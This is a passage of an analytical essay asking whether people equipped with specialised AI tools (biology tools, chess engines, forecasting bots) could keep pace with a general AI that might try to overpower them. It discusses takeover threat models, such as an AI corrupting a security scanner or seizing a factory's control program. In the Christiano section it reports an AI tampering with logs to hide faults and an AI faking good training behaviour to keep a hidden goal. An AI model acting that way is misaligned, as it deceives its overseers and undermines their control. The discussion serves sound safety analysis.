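These checks establish that a real scientist with a real project opened the account, but not who uses it afterwards. If the scientist hands the work to an AI agent, the agent gets access to the tool. Enforcing a rule against AI use would require a way to tell whether each request came from a person or a program, which has not worked well so far. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, found that barriers built into the tools did not keep today's AI agents out.

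A rule restricting a general AI's access to specialised tools would have to cover more than the tools themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, concludes that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough. It recommends also restricting the general models and the software that connects them to tools, with logging and human review for riskier work. It also warns that general AI may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool using published research and open software. In that case, withholding the tool would not stop the AI from doing similar work.

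No country could restrict specialised biological tools on its own. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) found that developers in 24 countries made the 57 leading tools, most of which had appeared within the 18 months before the survey. Many biological tools need so little computing power that export controls on advanced chips wouldn't stop people from making them. A regulator would have to revise its list of restricted tools constantly, and tools already available to download would remain available.

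These safeguards would hinder science to some extent. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) points out that the biological tools and datasets RAND has recommended protecting also contribute to some of today's most exciting medical advances. Carter and Butchello worry that identity checks favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They add that developers with small budgets or high staff turnover might struggle to maintain even the simplest checks.

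If a rule keeps AI agents away from a biological tool, it also takes the tool away from people who can use it only through an agent, and leaves it mainly with specialists who can manage without one. Many biological tools require users to prepare inputs in particular formats, write scripts and interpret technical output, and scientists increasingly leave this work to AI agents. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can already pick suitable biological tools and partly operate them.

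The earlier model gives a rough idea of whether such a rule would be worth having. In that model, people score 10 working alone and the AI scores 20, and a shared tool raises their scores to 60 and 90. Suppose people would score only 40 with the tool if they couldn't use AI agents to run it.

| Situation | People | AI | AI's chance, ratio form | AI's chance, difference form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
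| No tool exists | 10 | 20 | 67% | 60% |
| Shared tool, no rule | 60 | 90 | 60% | 77% |
| Rule holds | 40 | 20 | 33% | 31% |
| People obey the rule, the AI gets the tool anyway | 40 | 90 | 69% | 88% |

If the rule holds, people are much safer than with no rule, even though it makes the tool less useful to them. If only people obey it, they are worse off than if the tool had never existed. With these invented numbers, the rule lowers the AI's overall chance of winning if the rule's chance of holding is more than about one in four in the ratio form, or one in five in the difference form. That is a low threshold, but a general AI capable of defeating humanity is also the one most likely to get around the rule. A rule that works well against the agents of 2026 might have much less than a one-in-four chance of holding against that AI.

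### How often need and availability come together

For specialised systems to make a general AI more dangerous, it must need them and be able to get them. The general models of late 2026 often meet both conditions. They are worse than specialised systems at fast and precise control of robots, and Berman and colleagues note that ready-made walking controllers are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots. The engine behind Queen is open source. In biology, more than half of the tools that worry assessors most are free to download, though the comparisons above don't settle how much a general model would lose without them.

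An AI that outperforms people at nearly everything could write or train many of its own specialised systems, most easily those built from public data with modest computing power. Developers often release these systems openly. It couldn't make systems that depend on private experiments, and companies guard those. So the systems that such an AI could get most easily are often the ones it needs least. The exceptions deserve the most attention. A developer might train a model on costly private data and then publish the weights, or a drug company might give a general AI full access to its laboratory software. In either case, the AI would receive something it couldn't have made without doing the experiments.

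Many more systems would save such an AI time or money without giving it a new skill. An openly available protein-design model could save it weeks of training its own, and a fast one could let it test far more designs. These savings might matter a great deal if the AI were short of computing power or had to act before people noticed it.

As general models improve, a general AI is likely to already have the skills of more and more specialised systems. Those systems would then mainly benefit people, and whether people gain enough to protect themselves depends partly on how much of the systems' ability they can draw out.

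## What it costs people and machines to use a specialised system

In the model of a shared tool, people could use 60% of a specialised system's ability and a general AI could use 90%. Those numbers were invented, and different ones would have changed whether the tool helped or hurt people. Experiments with people, and a few with machines, give some idea of the real shares.

### From a question to a result

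Suppose a biochemist wants a protein that blocks a virus. She has to know that programs for designing one exist, and which to pick. She has to put her question in the program's format, which may mean finding a file of the virus's structure and cleaning it up. She waits while the program runs. It returns, say, 500 candidates with scores, and she has to judge which candidates to trust. Then she has to order some of the proteins and test them.

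A general AI would go through the same steps, but would find different ones difficult. It has probably read about most published programs, and it can convert a file in seconds. Waiting matters little if other copies of it can work in the meantime. Judging the candidates takes knowledge of proteins, which it may not have. Acting on the answer could well be harder for the AI than for the biochemist, who has a lab, a budget and colleagues to help her. So the premise that an AI can use a tool at least as easily as people can may hold for preparing the input but not for testing the proteins.

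People who expect specialised AI to help a general AI often treat two separate claims as one: that a general AI operates tools more easily than people do, and that a ready-made tool saves the AI from having to build its own links to laboratories, machines and institutions. A hospital's scan-reading program, for example, already has a feed from the scanners, access to patients' records, and doctors who act on its reports. A general AI might be no better than a doctor at operating this program and still gain a great deal from these links. It could gain from them even if it read scans better than the program does. Such links are therefore an exception to the earlier point that an AI has no use for a tool whose skill it already has.

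Nearly all the evidence is about the cost of operating tools.

### Brief tasks, long tasks and long tasks made of brief ones

Grace suggests that people with good tools might not fall far behind AI agents, but lists three advantages an agent would still have. First, there may be no tool with the agent's ability, for instance if training a system that capable always produces an agent. Second, an agent can fit every part of a job to the final goal, while a tool does its part without regard to what that part is for. Third, people use their own mental abilities more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

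Grace is unsure how much the first two matter. She thinks smoothness matters mainly for tasks that are brief, fast and unimportant. People who are good at mental arithmetic probably buy cheaper groceries, but they don't make much better decisions about large sums, because anyone will take the trouble to find a calculator for those. So she suggests that people with tools might be nearly as good as an agent on large, important tasks.

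Grace compares a person using a tool with an agent that has the same ability built in. A general AI that calls a separate protein-design system still has to write a request and read the reply, as a person does, and the system takes no more account of the AI's goal than of the biochemist's. The AI therefore keeps only part of the advantage Grace describes.

Her reply is easier to test with invented numbers. Suppose that each time they use a tool, a person needs five minutes for preparation and reading, and an AI needs one second. If the tool runs for ten seconds, the person takes 31 times as long as the tool alone. If it runs for a month (160 working hours), the five minutes add about 0.05%. So far Grace is right, but the month-long task here is a single request, and many large projects consist of many small ones.

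| Job | Tool alone | Person with the tool | AI with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ten-second request | 10 seconds | 5 minutes 10 seconds | 11 seconds |
| One month-long request | 1 month | 1 month and 5 minutes | 1 month and 1 second |
| 57,600 ten-second requests, one after another | 1 month | 31 months | 1.1 months |
| The same 57,600 requests, sent all at once | 1 month | 1 month and 5 minutes | 1 month and 1 second |

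If the tool runs for a time t at each use, with an overhead of c, then overhead takes up c / (t + c) of the total time. The number of uses cancels out, so a project can last for years and still lose nearly all of its time to overhead. For a given overhead, the share lost depends on how long the tool can run before somebody has to step in.

A literature review can involve thousands of small tasks. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to review the experiments on how well people and generative AI work together. One agent judged the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records, another assessed the full text of the 2,403 that passed, and a third extracted the numbers from the 420 papers that qualified, making over 18,000 tasks in total. The agents were general models, but the arithmetic would be the same for a specialised screening program. If somebody operated it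 one request at a time, with five minutes of overhead on each, the overhead would take more than nine working months.

In practice, a person would hand over all 15,495 abstracts in one file, because whether one qualifies doesn't depend on the others. Grace's reply still holds for work that people can batch this way. It also holds when each question depends on the previous answer but the steps are slow. If every laboratory experiment takes a week, five minutes of thought between experiments adds very little delay.

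Having a person choose each step for a specialised system fails when the task is a long chain of quick steps that each need judgement, such as finding a way into a computer network or debugging a large program. A script could choose the steps instead, but only if a fixed rule is good enough. Otherwise the person needs another AI to choose them, and that AI has to be fairly general.

Asking many questions at once is easier than checking many answers at once. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each of three stages, about 0.5% of the agents' work, and had an agent from a different model family check a larger sample. They call their own checks small and warn that a mistake at an early stage can affect everything after it. People can keep up with a fast tool by reading fewer of its answers, but then they miss more of its mistakes.

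### How much of an AI's ability reaches the person using it

The best evidence on specialised AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments. The experiments came out between January 2020 and mid-2023, so most of the AI systems were specialised ones that predicted or classified something. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

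The experiments in which the AI alone beat people alone are the most informative about interfacing cost. In these, people with AI did 0.74 better than people alone and 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Together, these figures put the AI about 1.28 ahead of unaided people, so its help closed about 58% of the gap. The sum is rough, because the review averaged the two comparisons separately. The 58% is also not quite the same measure as the share in the model of a shared tool, which counts from zero rather than from people's unaided level. Still, it suggests that people commonly lose much of the benefit a better AI could give them.

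Most of the loss in these experiments probably comes from how people judge the AI's answers. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI suggested an answer and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. They hypothesise that people can tell when to overrule the AI only if they are better than the AI at the task.

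If they are right, specialised AI is hardest to use well where people need it most. The bird result is more encouraging, because people and AI together did better than either alone, which the model of a shared tool doesn't allow for. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat them by 0.46 on average. An AI that sometimes helps an expert is worth having even if the expert is better, provided she knows when to ignore it.

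General models haven't removed the loss from combining people with AI. The 2026 review covered only generative AI, and nearly all of its studies were new. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. In the smaller group of results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, because those studies may have differed in other ways too.

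The most useful experiment for a breakdown by step concerns medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions from a set of ten medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three groups each consulted a general model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

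When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, the models mentioned one in only about 69% of cases, because people left out symptoms or the models misread what people wrote. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers less than 34.5% of the time, although the models had often suggested one. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

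The participants got about 36% of what the models could do alone, which is below the 45% at which the shared tool left people worse off on both measures. The control group did better at naming conditions than any of the groups with a model. In the model of a shared tool, people use a tool only when it beats working alone, but these participants had no way of knowing that theirs didn't.

The 36% may not apply to specialised AI in general. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also members of the public with no medical training, who are not the people who would run a protein designer or a vulnerability scanner. But training doesn't always solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which an AI's help did not make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays, and the AI alone did better than the radiologists with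 or without its help.

Acting on an answer can be the hardest part of using an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone on a series of tasks modelled on a standard virology procedure. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading general models of mid-2025. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is no real difference. The group with the models tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

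The trial couldn't measure what share of the models' ability the novices used, because a language model can't do laboratory work by itself and so had no score to compare with theirs. So few people finished that the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. But these models did very well on written biology tests, and little of that ability turned into finished work at the bench. A general AI that had to rely on untrained people to carry out its instructions would presumably have the same difficulty.

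### Chess with engines

Chess has the longest record of people working with a specialised AI that is better than they are. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player could consult an engine. In the later "freestyle" tournaments, teams could use as many engines as they liked. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares play in eight freestyle tournaments from 2005 to 2008 with that of engines playing alone in the same years. It uses a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move that engine rated best, but they did slightly worse than the engines playing alone on two measures of the average size of mistakes. So people may have been adding something in those years, but not much.

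*Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the same players' results in ordinary chess tournaments, tournaments where they played with engines, and tournaments where engines they had chosen and tuned played by themselves. Once engines were involved, skill at chess no longer predicted good results. Results depended on how well a player selected, adjusted and worked with engines, and this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill at chess. This is fairly direct evidence that the effort needed to use a specialised system varies a lot between people, and that an expert in the subject may not be the best person to operate it.

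Even that contribution seems to have shrunk since. The best place to look for it is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any engine. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) says he used to win by finding ideas further ahead than engines could search. In the world championship final that he won, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring an opponent into advancing a single pawn, as part of a plan that engines could not find, but the game was still a draw. Edwards thinks that neural-network engines, which had arrived in the previous two years, have left people very little to contribute besides long manoeuvres like this.

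The next final produced 126 draws and 10 wins. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) says all ten wins came about because one of the players died. Tani's 2026 report of the same title says the following final was 54% complete and every finished game was a draw. Programs have also taken over what used to be the human partner's main task, deciding which engine to trust in a given position (Marginal Revolution, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers*, 2024).

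If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, two very strong opponents will draw whether or not one of them has a little extra help, so draws don't prove that people add nothing. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?* suggests testing this by having players with engines face engines alone. But whatever people still contribute is too small to decide games at the top.

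In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of research on chess, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) explain why a user's help can make an engine's play worse. The further an engine is ahead of its user, the fewer of its moves the user can improve, but the user can still spoil good ones. Ciancarini and Pareschi expect people to remain useful for setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

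In chess, people can use a specialised AI with almost no loss of its ability. A beginner who copies Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish while contributing nothing. People lose part of a better tool's ability when they insist on judging its answers. Chess players can stop judging because the engine's answer is a move they can play at once, and because the engine is designed to win the game, which is also the player's goal.

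Most tools are harder to obey than a chess engine. When a scanner reports a security flaw in a power company's software, an engineer still has to decide whether the report is correct and the fix is worth shutting down a substation for an afternoon. Trusting a tool completely also works only if nobody has tampered with it. For a general AI trying to harm the company, corrupting the scanner might be easier than beating it.

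People can also learn from a tool in advance, which is slow but means they don't have to consult it when a decision is urgent. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers taught four leading grandmasters chess ideas that came from AlphaZero, a neural-network program, and didn't appear in human games. The grandmasters then solved positions better without any program's help.

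### General models as users of specialised tools

General models can already operate chains of specialised scientific programs. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, by Swanson and colleagues, describes the Virtual Lab, a team of language-model agents built to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. One agent set the agenda, others took roles such as immunologist and machine-learning expert, and a critic looked for mistakes. The agents built a pipeline from three programs. ESM evaluated possible mutations to four known nanobodies, AlphaFold-Multimer modelled the structures of the altered versions, and Rosetta refined those structures. The agents then ranked the results with a formula that weighted the programs' scores.

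The pipeline produced 92 designs. In laboratory tests, at least two bound to recent variants of the virus that the original nanobodies had not bound to. So the agents managed to find suitable programs, prepare their inputs and make some sense of their outputs, the steps where ordinary users lose time. People still had to do the laboratory work. And since no team of scientists did the same job with the same programs, we can't tell whether the agents used them more efficiently than people would have.

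Later work from 2026 shows mixed results. The agents in *AutoAnalysis* searched a bibliographic database, found readable copies of papers and extracted figures from them with little human involvement. In biology, Lee and colleagues found that agents could choose suitable tools but only partly operate them. Connecting to a specialised system can also be difficult for machines. In Robocurve's bottle experiment, better control software removed most of Astra's original cost, which had therefore come from the connection between the model and the robot arms.

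Queen, the chess model from Princeton, plays worse than the engine network inside it, while a beginner copying the network's moves would have played as well as the network. A machine can therefore use a specialised system less well than a person with no skill. The loss in playing strength isn't permanent, because a larger general model could also copy the moves if someone connected it to the network properly.

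One objection to the idea that AIs can easily use specialised systems is that being software doesn't in itself help a program use other software. A spreadsheet can't play chess just because there is a chess engine on the same computer. Today's general models use a separate program much as people do, by writing a request and reading the reply, and they have no direct access to what goes on inside it. If the reply is strange, the model has to work out why, and it may get that wrong, as a person might.

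People and a general AI may not be equal, though. Operating software is a cognitive task, so such an AI would presumably be better at it than people, but nobody knows by how much. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with a language model playing the patient, and the simulated patients got better results from the same chatbots than the human participants had. This is only a hint, because the chatbots were general models and the simulated patients didn't behave much like real ones, but it is a rare comparison of people and machines using the same AI for the same task.

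Speed is the AI's most reliable advantage. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of correspondence chess says that automated share trading reacts in under 10 milliseconds, while a person needs about 250 milliseconds just to approve a suggestion. Another contributor replies that many important decisions, such as whom to hire or how to design a product, gain little from being made 100 times faster. Grace makes the same point, and it has the same limit here, since designing a product can involve thousands of quick calculations.

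### Shared connections

Until recently, developers had to write separate code to connect each general model to each tool, so M models and N tools needed up to M × N connectors. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for requests and replies that Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares to USB-C. Each model and each tool now needs to support the standard only once, so M + N implementations are enough. In an example from *How MCP Reduces AI Tool Integration* (Wondrasek, 2026), five models and ten tools need 50 connectors without the standard and 15 with it. For 100 models and 1,000 tools, the number falls from 100,000 to 1,100.

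Developers have widely adopted the standard. WorkOS's *Everything your team needs to know about MCP in 2026* reports about 97 million monthly downloads of the standard's two main software kits, though downloads are a poor measure of use. Anthropic gave the standard to a foundation in December 2025, so no single company controls it.

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how a model without such connections has to work through its user, who opens the calendar or runs the program and reports back, while the model guesses at whatever the user leaves out. By removing this go-between, the standard reduces the AI's work in preparing requests and getting answers, but it doesn't help the AI judge whether a protein design is any good.

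People benefit from the same connections when they use a tool through an AI agent. But they then depend on the agent as well as the tool, so using the tool this way doesn't help if the agent is the AI they need protection from.

The standard also means that connecting software now takes little work, so a general AI saves less by finding a tool that somebody has already connected. This doesn't apply to links to the physical world. Grace points out that whoever owns a factory benefits from the knowledge of the people who built it, even if nobody ever wrote that knowledge down. An AI that took over the factory's control program could use the machines, the suppliers and the staff, none of which it could download. No experiment has measured how useful this access would be, but it could easily be more useful to an AI than any skill the program has. It would last only as long as the staff kept following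 the program's instructions.

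## Whether people equipped with specialised AI could keep pace with a general AI

People using a specialised system usually get only part of its ability. They could still keep pace with a general AI if its remaining advantages over them made little difference. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, argues that this is likely.

They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody builds an AI that far outperforms today's people in many fields and can plan years ahead. But they think most accounts of loss of control wrongly assume that people would face this AI without AI help of their own. By the time it exists, people will have AI systems that write code, predict how proteins fold and do much else, so it would have to overpower people who have that help. The general AI may have the same kind of help itself.

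### Why planning further ahead might not pay

Barak and Edelman sort goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Designing a bridge that carries a given load at the lowest cost is a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before building it. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal. They say an AI could do it only if AIs with long-term goals were far more useful in several key fields than AIs with short-term ones. They doubt that long-term goals will give AIs such an advantage.

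Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. Elaborate computer models of the weather beat simple rules of thumb by a wide margin over a few days, but the lead shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, and eventually it disappears. They expect the same of companies and countries. A standard formula for chaotic systems shows why better knowledge buys so little time. Suppose that a small error e in what a forecaster knows doubles every d days, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size E. The forecast then lasts for

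T = d × log₂(E / e)

If the errors in a forecast double every week, an AI whose knowledge is a thousand times as precise as people's can forecast only about ten weeks further ahead than they can. Another thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about ten more weeks.

Barak and Edelman argue that the work people can check on its own merits is also the easiest to train an AI to do. If an AI receives a reward only at the end of a long chain of actions, and any action may lead to a dead end, it seldom reaches the reward and so has little to learn from. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI engineers to be much more useful than AI chief executives. People can put AI engineers to work for them without being as clever as the engineers, because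 checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists a very long time to discover.

They illustrate this with two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. An adviser in the first firm might suggest selling a product at a loss and explain that this would increase the firm's market share. The executive can follow that reasoning and watch whether the share rises. The AI executive of the second firm picks a strategy that has no short explanation, just as a chess engine may sacrifice its queen because of what follows on thousands of branches. The firm would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to benefit from it. They think the AI executive would have little or no advantage over the human one in a business full of surprises.

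Both firms have AI engineers, so any difference between them has to come from their leadership. This offers an answer to the dilemma about shared tools, because the general AI can have every specialised system that people have, use each one well, and still be only slightly ahead.

But short-term AI isn't always specialised. Barak and Edelman count self-driving cars and trading programs as short-term AI, and a general model can be short-term too, if its only goal is to finish the current document or program. A specialised system could also have a long-term goal, such as managing one forest for a century. Their argument supports specialised AI only to the extent that specialised systems can do the important short-term work. If people refused to use general models, they would need a good specialised system for each important job.

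The line between the two kinds of work is also less clear than the two firms suggest. A reader commenting on the essay points out that scientists often pursue long programmes. Richard Hamilton outlined how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but it wasn't obvious that his outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

### Chief executives' test scores

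Barak and Edelman support the claim that intelligence matters less for long-range decisions with men's scores on the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only 0.85 above, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

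Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the essay, thought this was its weakest point. Executives also need experience and several mental abilities that are only loosely correlated, and companies don't always pick the best candidate. The scores are about what one would expect if intelligence helped a fair amount. Suppose companies pick the one person in a thousand who is best at running a company, and this skill has a correlation of 0.25 with the test score. Those people would score 0.84 standard deviations above average, almost exactly the Swedish figure. If companies choose less well, the true correlation must be higher. The Swedish scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for the largest.

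Edelman agreed that this might be the weakest part of the essay, but answered that even if cleverer executives do better, good short-term AI might make up the whole difference. This argument is better than the one from test scores because it holds even if intelligence helps executives, as long as they can get enough of it from advisers.

### Unpredictable worlds and quick corrections

Another objection is that the argument misapplies chaos theory. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they don't mean chaos in the full technical sense, but it matters to their argument that small initial differences can have large effects. Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the details, but a plan may not depend on them. Someone playing the chess engine Stockfish can predict that they will lose without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, a general AI might not know which bank will fail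 next year, but could still predict that having more money and computers will leave it better placed whatever happens.

An AI could also do well by reacting quickly instead of looking far ahead. Suppose that errors in a plan double every day. They would grow 128-fold between weekly reviews by people, but only 3% between hourly reviews by an AI. Quick corrections become more valuable as the world gets harder to predict, so the unpredictability that limits long-term planning would favour a faster AI.

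In the discussion of the essay, Barak suggested that simple rules often do better than very complicated ones in a chaotic world. A business may give up profit to grow faster, he said, but it has to make measurable progress on something. If he is right, people and a general AI would follow similar strategies, and people could understand what the AI was doing. People could still lose to an AI that carried out the same simple strategy faster.

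Another reader points out in a comment that the AI needs only one elaborate plan that gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman are right only if every such plan fails. Their evidence is about what usually happens, so it can't rule out an exception. But that doesn't make an exception likely, since a plan that works only if nothing unexpected happens for five years will probably fail, whoever makes it.

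Christiano agreed with much of the essay. He was sceptical of stories in which an AI outwits humanity through endlessly subtle plans, and he expected AI's relative strength to be in short, well-defined decisions. He thought most planning was short-term thinking about long-term questions. If so, short-term AI could help human executives plan as well as build, but it would also be harder to say what an AI with only short-term goals could not do.

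### Short-term training that produces long-term goals

Christiano mainly disagreed about whether people could have powerful AI whose goals stay short-term. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and rewards it for how well the code performs in the first hour after release. The AI might learn to hide faults, for instance by tampering with the logs. A month later the engineers discover this and train the AI to stop. It may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that they would discover within a month. In the second case its goals extend to events a month away, although the engineers only wanted it to do a short task. Christiano roughly guessed a 40% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter, if developers kept to the methods of the time.

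He also described a second route, in which an AI that had somehow picked up a long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training so that the training did not change its goal. Developers who looked only at its behaviour could not tell it apart from an AI that simply did its job. He put the chance of this becoming a serious and stubborn problem at perhaps 25%.

Edelman replied that AIs would sometimes fail to cover up their tampering, and that companies would act once it cost them money, as they do with dishonest employees. On the second route, he said that long-term AIs would be the only powerful ones only if hidden goals arose almost every time, not just often. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if they arose less often than that, but pointed out that developers might still be unable to tell which systems had them. Knowing that most advisers are honest doesn't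 help the human firm much if it can't tell which ones are.

Barak suggested dividing the work among several AIs, each with its own training and objective. One would write code to improve a stated measure, such as how fast a web page loads, and another would look for bugs. Christiano compared the people in charge of such a system to laypeople overseeing the senior engineers who build Amazon, if every engineer cared only about looking good that day. He thought the arrangement might work, depending on how far the AIs were ahead of the people.

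Christiano's coder can tamper with logs because it has learned about servers, users and, to some extent, the business. A protein-structure predictor has learned about none of these, so it has far fewer ways to deceive anyone. People who relied on specialised systems like this would avoid much of the problem of deception, but they would get help with fewer kinds of work.

### Forecasting as a test

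Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with AI's help, because people can extend their own intelligence by using other intelligences as tools. They grant that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine, but they think few real tasks are like chess. In many others, they argue, chance causes most of the remaining error, and people already do about as well as anyone could. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

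As long as AI does what people ask, whoever has the best AI can do at least as well as it does by copying its answers. That makes the claim about intelligence close to true by definition. In a struggle for control, though, the best AI may be the opponent, and it won't share its answers. People would have only the systems they could trust, and their chances would depend on how far those systems lag behind the best AI.

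Forecasting gives some idea of whether people could keep pace with a general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts.

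In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it also raised a fair question about whether AI forecasts mostly copy the market. An AI that does so can't help people decide when the market is wrong. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it could see.

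Contests against current human forecasters avoid the problem of the old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The bots trailed by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest on the same platform, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

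So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held up, but only just. If chance limits forecasters to about the level of the best people, the bots should stop improving at about their current level. The small change between spring and summer fits that, though two seasons are far too few to tell. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. In 1980, people might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. Researchers then found superforecasters, who did better, and later found ways to combine many people's forecasts that did better still.

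People can also buy or rent much of this foresight. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, the best AI forecasters are mostly specialised systems that startups have built around general models, and ordinary general models are about six months behind. Many top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the contests come close to the comparison that Barak and Edelman asked for, between people with AI and AI by itself. At the end of 2026, the two are roughly tied.

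The evidence on business judgement is less encouraging. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked managers, investors and general models to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while the fundraising was still going on. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs of projects in the right order. The best human forecaster managed about 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Since the model did so much better, luck in the outcomes clearly wasn't what limited people. Combining people's predictions with the models' didn't beat the best model alone, so an executive in this position would do best to copy that model's answer. Thirty projects is a small sample, and fundraising on Kickstarter is over within weeks, but picking ventures is closer to an executive's job than most AI tests are.

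The prediction about persuasion is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people in existing tests gave up little or nothing, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. Researchers can hardly test whether people could be persuaded to do themselves serious harm. Barak and Edelman are sceptical for a similar reason, noting that a parent's intelligence helps little in getting a toy away from a child. But a general AI may not need anyone to act against their own interests. It could pay people well for work that looks harmless, and many would rightly think the job was good for them.

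### Tasks that last months or years

Evidence quickly becomes scarcer for forecasts further ahead, but among people, at least, skill still helps at long range. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. There may still be a ceiling on how well anyone can forecast, but the result suggests that most people are well below it on questions up to a year away.

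Nobody has a comparable result for AI over many years, because researchers don't want to wait decades for data. Planning also differs from predicting events, because a planner needs to know what will happen if someone takes a certain action. AI forecasters have been weaker at these conditional questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten a year later thought AIs were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an election.

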